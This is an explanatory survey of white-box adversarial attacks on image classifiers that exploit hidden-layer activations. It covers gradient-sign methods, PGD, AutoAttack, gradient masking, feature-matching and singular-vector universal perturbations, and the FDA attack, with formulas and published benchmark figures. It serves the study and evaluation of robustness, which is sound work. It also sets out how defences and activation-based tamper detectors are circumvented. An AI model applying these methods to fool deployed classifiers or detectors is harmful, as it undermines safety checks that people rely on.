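# Use of hidden-layer information in white-box adversarial attacks on neural networks

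## How white-box attacks work and what they can see inside a network

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake on it. The input is usually a photograph. The altered copy looks the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier puts it in the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They got AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, to label a handful of randomly chosen photographs as ostriches by making changes too small to notice.

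A white-box attack makes adversarial examples using full knowledge of the network, including every weight. Most such attacks use that knowledge only to compute how the network's final output responds to small changes in the input, and then change the input accordingly. Some researchers have built attacks that also use the intermediate values produced by the network's hidden layers, hoping to fool the network on more inputs, search faster, or find adversarial examples that also fool other networks. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

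### Layers, activations and neurons

An image classifier receives an image $x$, a long list of pixel values that researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1, and passes it through a chain of $n$ layers. With $f^i$ for layer $i$, the chain is

$$z(x) = f^n\big(f^{n-1}(\cdots f^1(x)\cdots)\big).$$

A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant to each result, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The final layer produces the logits $z(x)$, one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A fixed formula, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities: $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$.

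A hidden layer, or intermediate layer, is any layer between the input and the final output. Its activation is the list of numbers it produces for a given input, $h_j(x) = f^j(\cdots f^1(x)\cdots)$ for layer $j$. A neuron is one unit of a layer. In image networks, it is usually one channel of a feature map. Each channel is a grid of numbers that measure how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position in the image.

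Attacks that target particular neurons assume that single neurons are meaningful units, but Szegedy and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt this. They collected the images that most strongly activated a given neuron, then the images that most strongly activated a random mixture of neurons in the same layer. Within each collection, the images shared recognisable features to about the same degree. They concluded that the information is in the layer's activations as a whole. They judged the images by eye, so the evidence is suggestive at best, but it is a reason to check whether any given neuron-level attack does better than an attack on the whole layer.

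### The perturbation budget

The attacker wants an altered image $x' = x + \delta$ that the network misclassifies, with the size of the change $\delta$ kept within a limit $\epsilon$, called the perturbation budget. Most studies measure size by the largest change to any single pixel value, so the limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe this as an allowance that each pixel may use in full, with no limit on how many pixels change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps. Common budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10, which has small images in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Studies of transfer between models often allow 16/255. Success rates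 are not comparable across different budgets, or between untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class, and targeted attacks, which succeed only with a class the attacker chose beforehand.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers a simple explanation of why such small changes suffice. If a unit computes a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of $n$ pixel values, an attacker can move every value by $\epsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its weight. This changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. Because the budget limits each value separately, the total change grows with the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ and an average weight size of 0.01, the sum moves by about 47. Whole networks are not linear, but the paper argues that common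 designs, including ReLU networks, are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

### One gradient-sign step, and many

For a whole network the gradient takes the place of the weights. The attacker first needs a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that grows as the network does worse on $x$ given the correct label $y$. The standard choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also drives training, then yields $\nabla_x L(x,y)$: for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss changes. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of the full permitted size:

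$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

With a large perturbation budget of 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images made this way from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

A single step relies on the gradient at $x$ staying accurate across the whole budget, which it need not do. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it runs as follows:

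1. Start from a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^t$.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Clip any value that has left the budget back to its edge. This is the projection, $\Pi$.
5. Repeat from step 2, anywhere from ten to several thousand times.

Steps 2 to 4 in one line are

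$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

PGD with cross-entropy is an output-loss attack, which means it follows the gradient of a loss on the final output only. By the chain rule, that gradient depends on the weights of every hidden layer, but the attacker sets no goal for the hidden activations.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on individual images from 100,000 random starting points each and found that the final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients of the loss would do much better than PGD. If that were always true, hidden-layer attacks could add little on a known model. There turned out to be large exceptions, though most of them involved the output loss.

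### Measuring robustness, and mismeasuring it

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that a model gets wrong, but papers differ on which inputs they count. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly before an attack and 45 after it. Its robust accuracy is 45%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) divides by all attacked images, so the attack success rate is 55%. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) counts only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the rate is 50%.

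An attack can only put an upper limit on a model's robustness, because an input that survives one attack may fall to another. The best-known pitfall is gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attack to them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR conference and found that seven relied on masking. Its attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The paper also listed symptoms of masking: a single-step attack does better than an iterative one, an attack without gradients does better than one with them, or accuracy stays above zero even when the perturbation size is unlimited.

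Gradient attacks can fail because of rounding. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published defence where this happened to almost every entry of the gradient. Dividing all the logits by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, was enough to make the attack work again. That model kept 79.67% accuracy under their cross-entropy attack, but 41.16% under a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. On another defence, the same change of loss reduced accuracy from 89.48% to zero. Neither fix used hidden layers, so when a hidden-layer attack beats plain PGD on a defended model, the result shows little until the attack is also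 compared with one that uses a better output loss.

An adaptive attack is designed for the specific defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they studied, even though the inventors of nearly all of them had already tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this work cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis.

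Adversarial training has held up better. The trainer makes adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly, which amounts to solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. PGD approximates the inner maximum and ordinary training handles the outer minimum. When Croce and Hein re-tested the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues had trained this way, its robust accuracy at 8/255 came out at 44.04%, three points below the published figure.

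### AutoAttack, the default test

That re-test used AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled so that nobody would have to tune an attack by hand:

- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It runs for 100 steps on the cross-entropy loss.
- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aiming in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. For target class $t$ the loss is $-(z_y - z_t)\,/\,\big(z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2\big)$, where $z_{\pi_k}$ is the $k$-th largest logit. Rescaling the logits changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally and so has no effect.
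- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that carries the input across the boundary to each of nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack** is a random search of up to 5,000 queries that uses the model's scores and no gradients.

An input counts as robust under AutoAttack only if it survives all four component attacks. On 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. All four components work from the logits and none sets a goal for a hidden layer, so AutoAttack is the natural baseline for attacks that do.

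Papers from 2026 still treat AutoAttack as the default. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) takes its models from the top of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues call AutoAttack the most widely trusted benchmark, and their results support using it. When they gave an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model a module that rescales hidden activations, its robust accuracy rose by 9.5 points under 20 steps of PGD, from 49.12% to 58.66%, but by only 3 points under AutoAttack.

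Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* that AutoAttack is limited because it tests a single budget and does not indicate how far its result is from the true worst case. They built other combinations of attacks that, for the per-pixel budget, matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences. These combinations also search for errors in the final output, so beating AutoAttack does not by itself show that hidden layers contain extra information.

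### Known source, unseen target

White-box attacks assume full access to the model under attack. In the transfer setting, the attacker has full access to one network, the source model, and uses it to compute adversarial images. The attacker then tries these images on another network, the target model, whose weights and gradients the attacker cannot access. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers trained a substitute network using only the labels that a remote commercial classifier returned, then computed adversarial examples on the substitute. The commercial classifier misclassified 84.24% of them.

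How often an attack fools the network it was computed on is a poor guide to how often it fools other networks. Wang and colleagues computed adversarial examples on ResNet-50, a standard image network, at a budget of 16/255. Ten small gradient-sign steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but fooled VGG-16, an older network of similar type, on only 36.5%, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different design, on 7.5%. One large step fooled ResNet-50 less often, on 49.2% of images, but fooled VGG-16 on 54.6% and the vision transformer on 11.9%. The extra steps seem to fit the attack to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that the other networks do not share. One proposed remedy is to use an attack objective based on hidden layers, on the theory that different networks learn similar intermediate features.

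Such attacks are white-box with respect to the source model, even when they are meant to transfer to a different target model. The attacker reads activations and gradients from the source model's hidden layers but never sees the target's. If the attack also succeeds on the target, that is evidence that the two networks share some weakness.

### Three ways to use a hidden layer

An attacker can define the attack's objective on hidden layers, change the gradient as it passes back through them, or apply the perturbation to them.

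A hidden-layer objective is a loss on hidden activations that the attacker optimises instead of the output loss or together with it. The attacker can still use PGD and still perturbs the pixels within the usual budget. Tramèr and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker picks an image $x^*$ from another class and alters $x$ until its activation at some layer $j$ matches that of $x^*$, in effect making $\|h_j(x+\delta) - h_j(x^*)\|$ small.

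Attackers can also keep the output loss but change backpropagation, which works backwards from the output, multiplying by each layer's derivative in turn. They run the network forward as normal, then replace or rescale the derivative at a chosen layer, so the result at the pixels is no longer the true gradient. For a layer with no usable derivative, Athalye and colleagues substitute a smooth approximation on the backward pass only. In their survey of transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues also distinguish new objectives from changes to a model's forward or backward pass.

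An attacker can perturb the network's activations instead of the input, adding $\delta$ to $h_j(x)$ and letting the remaining layers process the sum. Szegedy and colleagues did this when they generated adversarial examples from each layer's output to train the layers above it. The method requires write access to the running network, which someone who can only submit images does not have. A pixel budget such as 8/255 does not apply to activations, because they have no fixed scale. There may also be no image within the pixel budget, or no image at all, that would produce the altered activation.

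## What hidden layers can add in principle

Even when an attacker knows the whole model, hidden-layer objectives can help if the attacker cannot search the perturbation budget perfectly or wants more than a wrong answer from one network on one image. Hidden layers add nothing when the search is perfect and that wrong answer is the only goal, but neither condition is safe to assume.

### The chain-rule argument

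Take any hidden layer $j$ and treat the output loss as a function of that layer's activation, $L(x,y) = \ell(h_j(x), y)$, so that $\ell$ covers everything the later layers do. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L = J_j(x)^\top \, \nabla_{h_j}\ell .$$

Here $J_j(x)$ is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix with a row for each activation and a column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one activation changes with one pixel value. The vector $\nabla_{h_j}\ell$ holds the rate at which the loss changes with each activation. Multiplying this vector by the transposed Jacobian gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value.

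The formula holds for every layer at once, so the gradient of an ordinary output-loss attack already passes through all of them. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, write out the Jacobian of the logits for a ReLU network with $L$ layers:

$$J_f(x) = W^L\, \Phi^{L-1}\, W^{L-1} \cdots \Phi^1\, W^1 .$$

The $W$s are the layers' weight matrices. Each $\Phi$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron active at $x$ and a 0 for each inactive neuron. The product includes every weight and the on-off state of every neuron.

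A hidden-layer objective $M(h_j)$ has the gradient $J_j(x)^\top \nabla_{h_j} M$, which uses the same Jacobian as the loss gradient with a different vector, so it doesn't give the attacker access to anything new. If anything, an attacker who uses $M$ alone loses information, because $\nabla_{h_j}\ell$ reflects which activations affect the loss through the later layers, and $\nabla_{h_j}M$ need not.

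Now suppose the attacker could find the perturbation with the highest output loss anywhere in the budget. By definition no other perturbation does better, however the attacker came by it. For this to settle whether the network makes a mistake, though, the loss has to be the right one, and cross-entropy isn't quite. Imagine three classes. One perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.34 and the others with 0.33 each, and a second leaves it with 0.40 against 0.60 and 0. The first has the higher cross-entropy (1.08 against 0.92), but only the second is an error. The margin loss that Carlini and Wagner introduced avoids this problem:

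$$\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y .$$

This objective is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest logit. As Croce and Hein point out, its global maximum is therefore positive whenever an adversarial example exists. An attacker who could maximise it exactly would find an adversarial example for every image that has one, so using hidden layers could at most save time.

Exact maximisation is infeasible for networks of useful size. According to *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), an exact answer for one input could then take a few hours on a network of only a few hundred neurons. Practical attacks instead follow gradients to a point that may not be the maximum.

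### When the search stalls

The simplest way for a gradient attack to stall is through rounding. Consider a network with two classes and one hidden neuron, whose activation $h$ may be negative. The correct class has logit $100h$ and the other class has logit 0. At the clean image $h = 2$, so the logit margin, the lead of the correct class, is 200. With two classes the cross-entropy gradient reduces to

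$$\nabla_x L = p_{\text{other}}\,\big(\nabla_x z_{\text{other}} - \nabla_x z_y\big),$$

and $p_{\text{other}}$ is about $e^{-200}$, or $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. The computer therefore stores the probability as zero, and the gradient is exactly zero at every pixel. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD never moves. A random start helps only if it happens to bring the margin below about 104, where the probability becomes large enough to store.

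A hidden-layer objective lets the attack resume. The attacker takes an image of the other class, for which $h^* = -2$, and tries to reduce the squared distance $(h - h^*)^2$. At the clean image this distance is 16 and its derivative with respect to $h$ is 8, which 32-bit arithmetic handles easily. The attacker changes each pixel in the direction that lowers $h$.

But the attacker can also fix the problem without using the hidden layer. The margin loss here equals $-100h$ and its derivative is $-100$, so raising it also means lowering $h$. Since PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, an attack on the margin loss takes the same step as the hidden-layer attack. Cross-entropy also works if the attacker first divides the logits by 100, because the margin is then 2 and the other class has a probability of 0.12.

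This happened with defensive distillation. Its inventors trained a network with the logits divided by a "temperature" of 100, then removed the division when using it. They reported that attacks on MNIST digits succeeded 0.5% of the time, against 91% with a temperature of 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the network had learned larger logits, whose absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an undistilled network. As a result, the gradient usually rounded to zero. Attacks on the logits succeeded on every image they tried. Dividing the logits by the temperature also made an older iterative attack work, but not the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

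Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, rescale the logits systematically. Before every step, they divide the logits by the gap between the two largest, then multiply them by a factor $t$. If $t$ is too large, the gradient vanishes as above, and if it is too small, the loss becomes nearly flat. They choose the $t$ that makes the useful part of the gradient largest, since rounding errors then matter least. With two classes, this value is about 1.28, whatever the original gap. They tested the method on the CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients Croce and Hein had found to be almost entirely zero. Cross-entropy again left its accuracy at about 79%, while the rescaled loss reduced it to 40.12% and the margin loss to 40.07%. Yu, Gao and Xu (2021), in *LAFEAT*, had reduced the same model's accuracy to 39.81% with an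 attack that also uses hidden layers and takes up to 6,000 forward passes per image. The attacks that used only the output therefore achieved nearly all of this 39-point drop.

That model is also an extreme case. On the 14 other CIFAR-10 models that the 2025 paper tested at about the same per-pixel budget, rescaling lowered robust accuracy by 0.6 to 3.2 points. Not every output loss avoids the problem, either. GAMA-PGD, another published attack, left the extreme model at 79.69% robust accuracy.

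Searches also stall for reasons other than rounding. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes on adversarially trained models, and the loss tended to level off below the value reached by their version, which adjusts its step size automatically. Across 43 defended models, the self-adjusting steps lowered average robust accuracy under cross-entropy only slightly, from 54.84% to 54.00%. Changing the loss to the difference of logits ratio lowered it further, to 48.53%.

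*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa, 2024) describes a much stranger case of a gradient attack stalling. The researchers put a small denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained only the denoiser, on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data at a very low learning rate. Every part of the combined network is differentiable, and the denoiser has a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients pass through. The researchers also checked for numerical anomalies. Even so, 50 steps of PGD with five restarts lowered one such model's accuracy by only a few percentage points, although an adaptive attack could fool it on nearly every image.

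The adaptive attack was a variant of Athalye and colleagues' method, which replaces a layer's derivative on the backward pass. Knowing where in the network the gradient went wrong therefore helped here, but it wasn't strictly necessary, since attacks that use no gradients, such as Square Attack, also partly worked. Weng and colleagues note that when gradients are misleading only very close to the image, a little random noise can be enough to get the attack past them.

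### When displacement and error come apart

A hidden-layer objective can also be easy to optimise and still be the wrong one. Suppose an input consists of two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a hidden layer turns them into the activations $(x_1,\ 10x_2)$. The rest of the network uses only the first activation, as the logit margin, so the network is right as long as $x_1$ is positive. The clean input is $(0.5,\ 0)$, and the attacker may move it by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.

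An output-loss attack uses the whole budget on $x_1$ to lower the margin. The input moves to $(-0.5,\ 0)$, the margin falls to $-0.5$, and the network misclassifies the input. The hidden activation moves by a distance of 1.

Another attacker tries to push the hidden activation as far as possible from its clean value, which means maximising

$$\|h(x+\delta) - h(x)\|_2^2 = \delta_1^2 + 100\,\delta_2^2 .$$

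The best choice is to apply the whole perturbation to $x_2$. This moves the activation by 10, ten times as far as before, but the margin is still 0.5 and the class does not change.

The result depends on how the budget measures the size of a change. If each value could move by up to 1 independently, as in the usual per-pixel budget, the attacker would move both values by 1. The sign of the move in $x_1$ would not affect the displacement, so the attack would succeed or fail by chance.

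Steering towards an image of another class doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose the attacker picks the input $(-0.5,\ 3)$, which the network puts in the other class and whose activation is $(-0.5,\ 30)$. Under the Euclidean budget, the perturbation that brings the activation closest to this target again goes almost entirely into $x_2$, and $x_1$ falls only from 0.5 to 0.495. These objectives lack information about which activations affect the class. The attacker can supply this information by adding the output loss, or by training an auxiliary classifier, a small classifier on the hidden activations that would learn to disregard the second activation.

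All this assumes that the attacker wants this network to misclassify the input. Suppose instead a second program takes the same hidden layer as its input and changes its answer when the layer's second activation exceeds 5 in absolute value. The displacement attack easily changes this program's answer, while the attack on the first network's output does not. A company might well use one pretrained network for several tasks, and an attacker who doesn't yet know the later task has no output loss to optimize.

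Some defences add a detector that checks hidden activations for signs of tampering. An attacker facing one must make the network misclassify the input while keeping its hidden activations ordinary-looking. The perturbation with the highest output loss may be easy to detect, while one with a lower loss may go undetected. The attack's objective therefore has to include the hidden activations as well as the output.

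The remaining case in which hidden layers could help is an attack on another model. Even an input that maximises the source model's output loss is not guaranteed to fool a target model with different weights. Only transfer experiments can establish whether a hidden-layer objective produces inputs that fool the target more often.

### Why a feature-distance attack needs a random start

An attack that pushes an activation away from its clean value has no direction to follow at the beginning. The distance $D(\delta) = \|h_j(x+\delta) - h_j(x)\|_2^2$ is zero at $\delta = 0$ and can't be lower anywhere, so the clean image is a minimum. The gradient confirms it:

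$$\nabla_\delta D = 2\,J_j(x+\delta)^\top\big(h_j(x+\delta) - h_j(x)\big).$$

At $\delta = 0$ the bracket is zero, and so is the gradient. Without the square, the distance has no usable derivative there. Mądry and colleagues' version of PGD avoids the problem by starting at a random point, but a version that starts at the clean image never moves. Objectives that steer towards a different image's activation don't generally have this problem, because the clean image's activation differs from the target.

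*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) dealt with the same difficulty in a training method that makes a network's output less sensitive to small input changes. The distance there was between output probabilities, but the mathematics carries over. Since the first derivative vanishes, the curvature decides which direction is best:

$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

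where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at the clean image. Under a Euclidean budget the best direction is the dominant eigenvector of $H$, the direction in which the distance grows fastest. Power iteration finds it by multiplying a random vector by $H$ again and again, rescaling it each time. The method never needs $H$ itself, because the gradient a tiny step away from the clean image, divided by the size of the step, is a good approximation to the product.

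For the hidden-layer distance, $H = 2J_j^\top J_j$, which in the two-value example is a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 200. Multiplying a vector with equal parts $x_1$ and $x_2$ by $H$ once gives a direction with 100 times as much $x_2$ as $x_1$. A vector exactly along $x_1$ would keep that direction, but a random vector will almost never lie exactly along $x_1$. One iteration was also enough for good results on several benchmarks in the later paper *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017), though it measured the accuracy of the trained models and not the strength of an attack.

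### Singular vectors of a hidden layer

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, built an attack on this linear picture. They wanted a universal perturbation, a single pattern that changes the predicted class of most images when added to them. For a small perturbation $\varepsilon$, the change in a hidden layer is roughly $J_j(x)\,\varepsilon$. In a ReLU network this is exact until some neuron switches on or off. They therefore looked for the perturbation that makes the change largest:

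$$\max_{\varepsilon}\ \|J_j(x)\,\varepsilon\|_q \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\varepsilon\|_p = 1 .$$

The solution is called the $(p,q)$-singular vector of the Jacobian, and the maximum is the singular value. The norm $p$ measures the perturbation, and $p = \infty$ gives the usual per-pixel budget. The norm $q$ measures the change in the hidden layer, and a large $q$ gives more weight to the activations that change most. For a universal perturbation, the objective sums $\|J_j(x_k)\,\varepsilon\|_q^q$ over a batch of images $x_k$, which is equivalent to stacking the images' Jacobians into one tall matrix.

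For 64 images at the first pooling layer of VGG-19, an older image network, that matrix would take about 30 terabytes to store. The power method avoids building it. With $p = \infty$ it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random pattern $\varepsilon$.
2. Compute the hidden-layer change $J_j(x_k)\,\varepsilon$ for each image.
3. Raise the absolute value of every entry to the power $q-1$ and keep its original sign.
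4. Multiply by the transposed Jacobians, which takes one backward pass, and add up the results over the images.
5. Replace every entry with its sign to get the new $\varepsilon$, and return to step 2 until the pattern settles.
6. Multiply the final pattern by the perturbation budget.

With $p = q = 2$ and different scaling in steps 3 and 5, this becomes the textbook power method for $J_j^\top J_j$. The fast gradient sign method is also a special case. When there is one image and the loss replaces the hidden layer, the Jacobian is a single row and the solution is the sign of the gradient. Roth and colleagues show that PGD on a distance between clean and perturbed logits becomes the power method as the step size grows without limit, provided the network stays linear within the budget. Treating a hidden layer as the last layer gives the same result for feature-distance attacks.

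Khrulkov and Oseledets used 64 images, $q = 10$ and a budget of 10/255, and tested the patterns on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured the fooling rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes, including images the network had already misclassified. Attacking the best layer of each network gave fooling rates of 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 and 44% on ResNet-50. An earlier universal attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which uses the network's decision boundaries, reached only about 20% with 128 images and by their estimate needed about 3,000 images to reach 60%.

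Their measurements include real cases of the two-value example. In VGG-19, one layer had a singular value of 785 and a fooling rate of 60%, while a later one had a singular value of 3,064 and a fooling rate of 52%. Layers differ in scale, so the raw values are hard to compare, but a larger displacement did not mean more errors. The pattern computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 more often than VGG-16's own pattern did, 60% against 52%. Khrulkov and Oseledets still suggested the largest singular value as a measure of a network's robustness, because their three networks seemed to rank in roughly the right order. Their tables don't fully support this. In all four layers listed for both VGG networks, VGG-16 has the larger singular value, although it was harder to fool.

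A universal attack shows another gap in the chain-rule argument. The perturbation with the highest output loss on 64 images may not be the best one for the other 50,000, and most of the 1,000 classes don't appear among the 64. A hidden-layer objective that needs no labels could plausibly generalise better from so few images.

Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) make a more direct comparison in *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*. They computed singular-vector patterns from 256 images for nine newer networks, again at 10/255, and compared them with a universal output-loss attack trained on the same number of images. The singular vectors had the higher fooling rate on all nine networks, ranging from 13% on EfficientNet-B3 to 50% on ResNet-101, with 26% on a vision transformer. The output-loss attack ranged from 8% to 19%. The comparison is not quite even, because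 Kuvshinova et al. used 5,000 further images to help choose the layer and the value of $q$ for each network, and they describe no similar tuning for the output-loss attack. They suggest that the output-loss attack needs more training images than there are classes, so its disadvantage may well shrink with more data.

They also designed a sparse version that keeps only the largest entries at each iteration and changes 5% of the pixels. It fooled ResNet-152 on 95% of images and the vision transformer on 53%, but each changed pixel could take any brightness value, so these rates aren't comparable with those at 10/255. Both papers found that layers near the input worked best, but their results for $q$ differed. On VGG-19 the fooling rate had risen with $q$ up to about 5, whereas smaller values worked better on most of the newer networks.

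## Attacks compared on a single, fully known model

On one image and one fully known network, a hidden-layer objective can help only where the output-loss search falls short. Published trials show that this happens, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on which output-loss attack the researchers chose as a baseline. The benefit can look enormous when the baseline is plain PGD, but it is much smaller in the same trials when the baseline is AutoAttack.

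### Matching another image's activations

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, built an attack with no class label in its objective. It takes a source image $x$, which the attacker may alter, and a guide image $x_g$ from another class. It then looks for the altered image whose activation at layer $j$ comes closest to the guide's:

$$\min_{x'}\ \|h_j(x') - h_j(x_g)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty < 10/255 .$$

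They solved this with L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser that estimates curvature from past gradients and keeps every pixel value within its limits.

The attack worked on all six networks tested, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two networks trained wholly or partly on scenes. Each test used 100 random pairs of source and guide images. No altered image kept its source's label, and between 95% and 100% received the guide's label. On CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, the attack removed 88% of the distance between source and guide at the last hidden layer, but only about a third at the second convolutional layer.

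An attacker can steer hidden activations within an ordinary pixel budget, and the predicted class changes with them. Sabour and colleagues did not test whether this attack succeeds more often than an output-loss attack at the same budget. On undefended networks, the comparison would have shown little difference, because ordinary attacks already fool them on nearly every image.

The two kinds of attack had different effects inside the network. Among neurons in CaffeNet's fifth convolutional layer that were active for the source image, the altered image or both, 33% were active for both images after the feature-matching attack, compared with 70% after an output-loss attack. An output-loss attack can evidently change the label while leaving most of the earlier processing in place.

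Two of their side experiments limit what can be concluded from successful matching. When they gave CaffeNet random orthonormal weights, the attack got just as close to the guide at the last hidden layer as it had on the trained network, so matching activations doesn't require a weakness learned in training. On a CaffeNet fine-tuned to recognise photographic styles, matching the last hidden layer often failed, while matching the class scores worked easily. They suspected that fine-tuning had distorted the hidden layer so much that Euclidean distance there no longer meant much.

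They also tested the linear approximation that singular-vector attacks rely on, by replacing the network with its linearization around the source image. The resulting perturbations left at least 80% of the distance to the guide, while those computed on the true network left 50% or less in most layers. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) extended the target from a guide image to any list of activations, including one that does not come from an image.

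### Disrupting every layer at once

Ganeshan, B.S. and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, used no guide image. They reconstructed images from hidden activations and found that the reconstruction of a PGD-attacked image was still close to the clean image, even though the network misclassified the attacked one. Their Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) is designed to remove this remaining information about the clean image from every layer.

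At each position in a layer, the attack averages the clean image's activations over all channels. Activations above the average form the set $S_i$, which stands in for the evidence supporting the current prediction. The rest form $\bar S_i$. The attack then raises

$$\sum_i \Big[\log \big\|h_i(x')_{\bar S_i}\big\|_2 - \log \big\|h_i(x')_{S_i}\big\|_2\Big],$$

where the sum runs over every nonlinear layer. Strong activations become weaker and weak ones stronger. Ganeshan and colleagues admit that a high activation need not support the prediction, but they found the approximation good enough to use. Unlike a distance from the clean activation, this objective doesn't automatically have a zero gradient at the clean image.

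They also proposed two measures of how bad an error is. The new label's old rank is the position of the newly predicted class in the network's ranking of classes for the clean image. The old label's new rank is the position of the original class in the ranking for the attacked image. If a network mistakes a hound for a terrier and the two classes have only swapped first and second place, both measures are 2. High values mean that the network predicts an unrelated class and ranks the original class far down.

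The main trial used 5,000 ImageNet-style photographs, a budget of 4/255 and five steps of 1/255. The last row below is for a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training, and attacked with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255. The fooling rate is again the share of images whose predicted class changes.

| Network | Fooling rate, PGD with cross-entropy | Fooling rate, PGD with margin loss | Fooling rate, FDA | Old label's new rank, PGD with cross-entropy | Old label's new rank, FDA |
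|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.90% | 99.90% | 97.80% | 308 | 455 |
| ResNet-152 | 99.50% | 99.60% | 97.69% | 247 | 380 |
| Inception-v3 | 99.20% | 99.10% | 99.80% | 525 | 669 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 94.18% | 94.58% | 99.60% | 314 | 488 |
| PNASNet-Large | 92.60% | 92.40% | 99.00% | 336 | 512 |
| Logit pairing | 85.04% | 87.15% | 80.02% | 78 | 82 |

FDA caused more errors than PGD on three of the five ordinary networks, but fewer on the other two and on the network with logit pairing. Ganeshan and colleagues attribute PGD's poor results on the deeper networks to vanishing gradients. Rounding in the cross-entropy can't fully explain them, since the margin loss did no better on those networks. Five steps is also very few, and a longer run might well have closed the gap.

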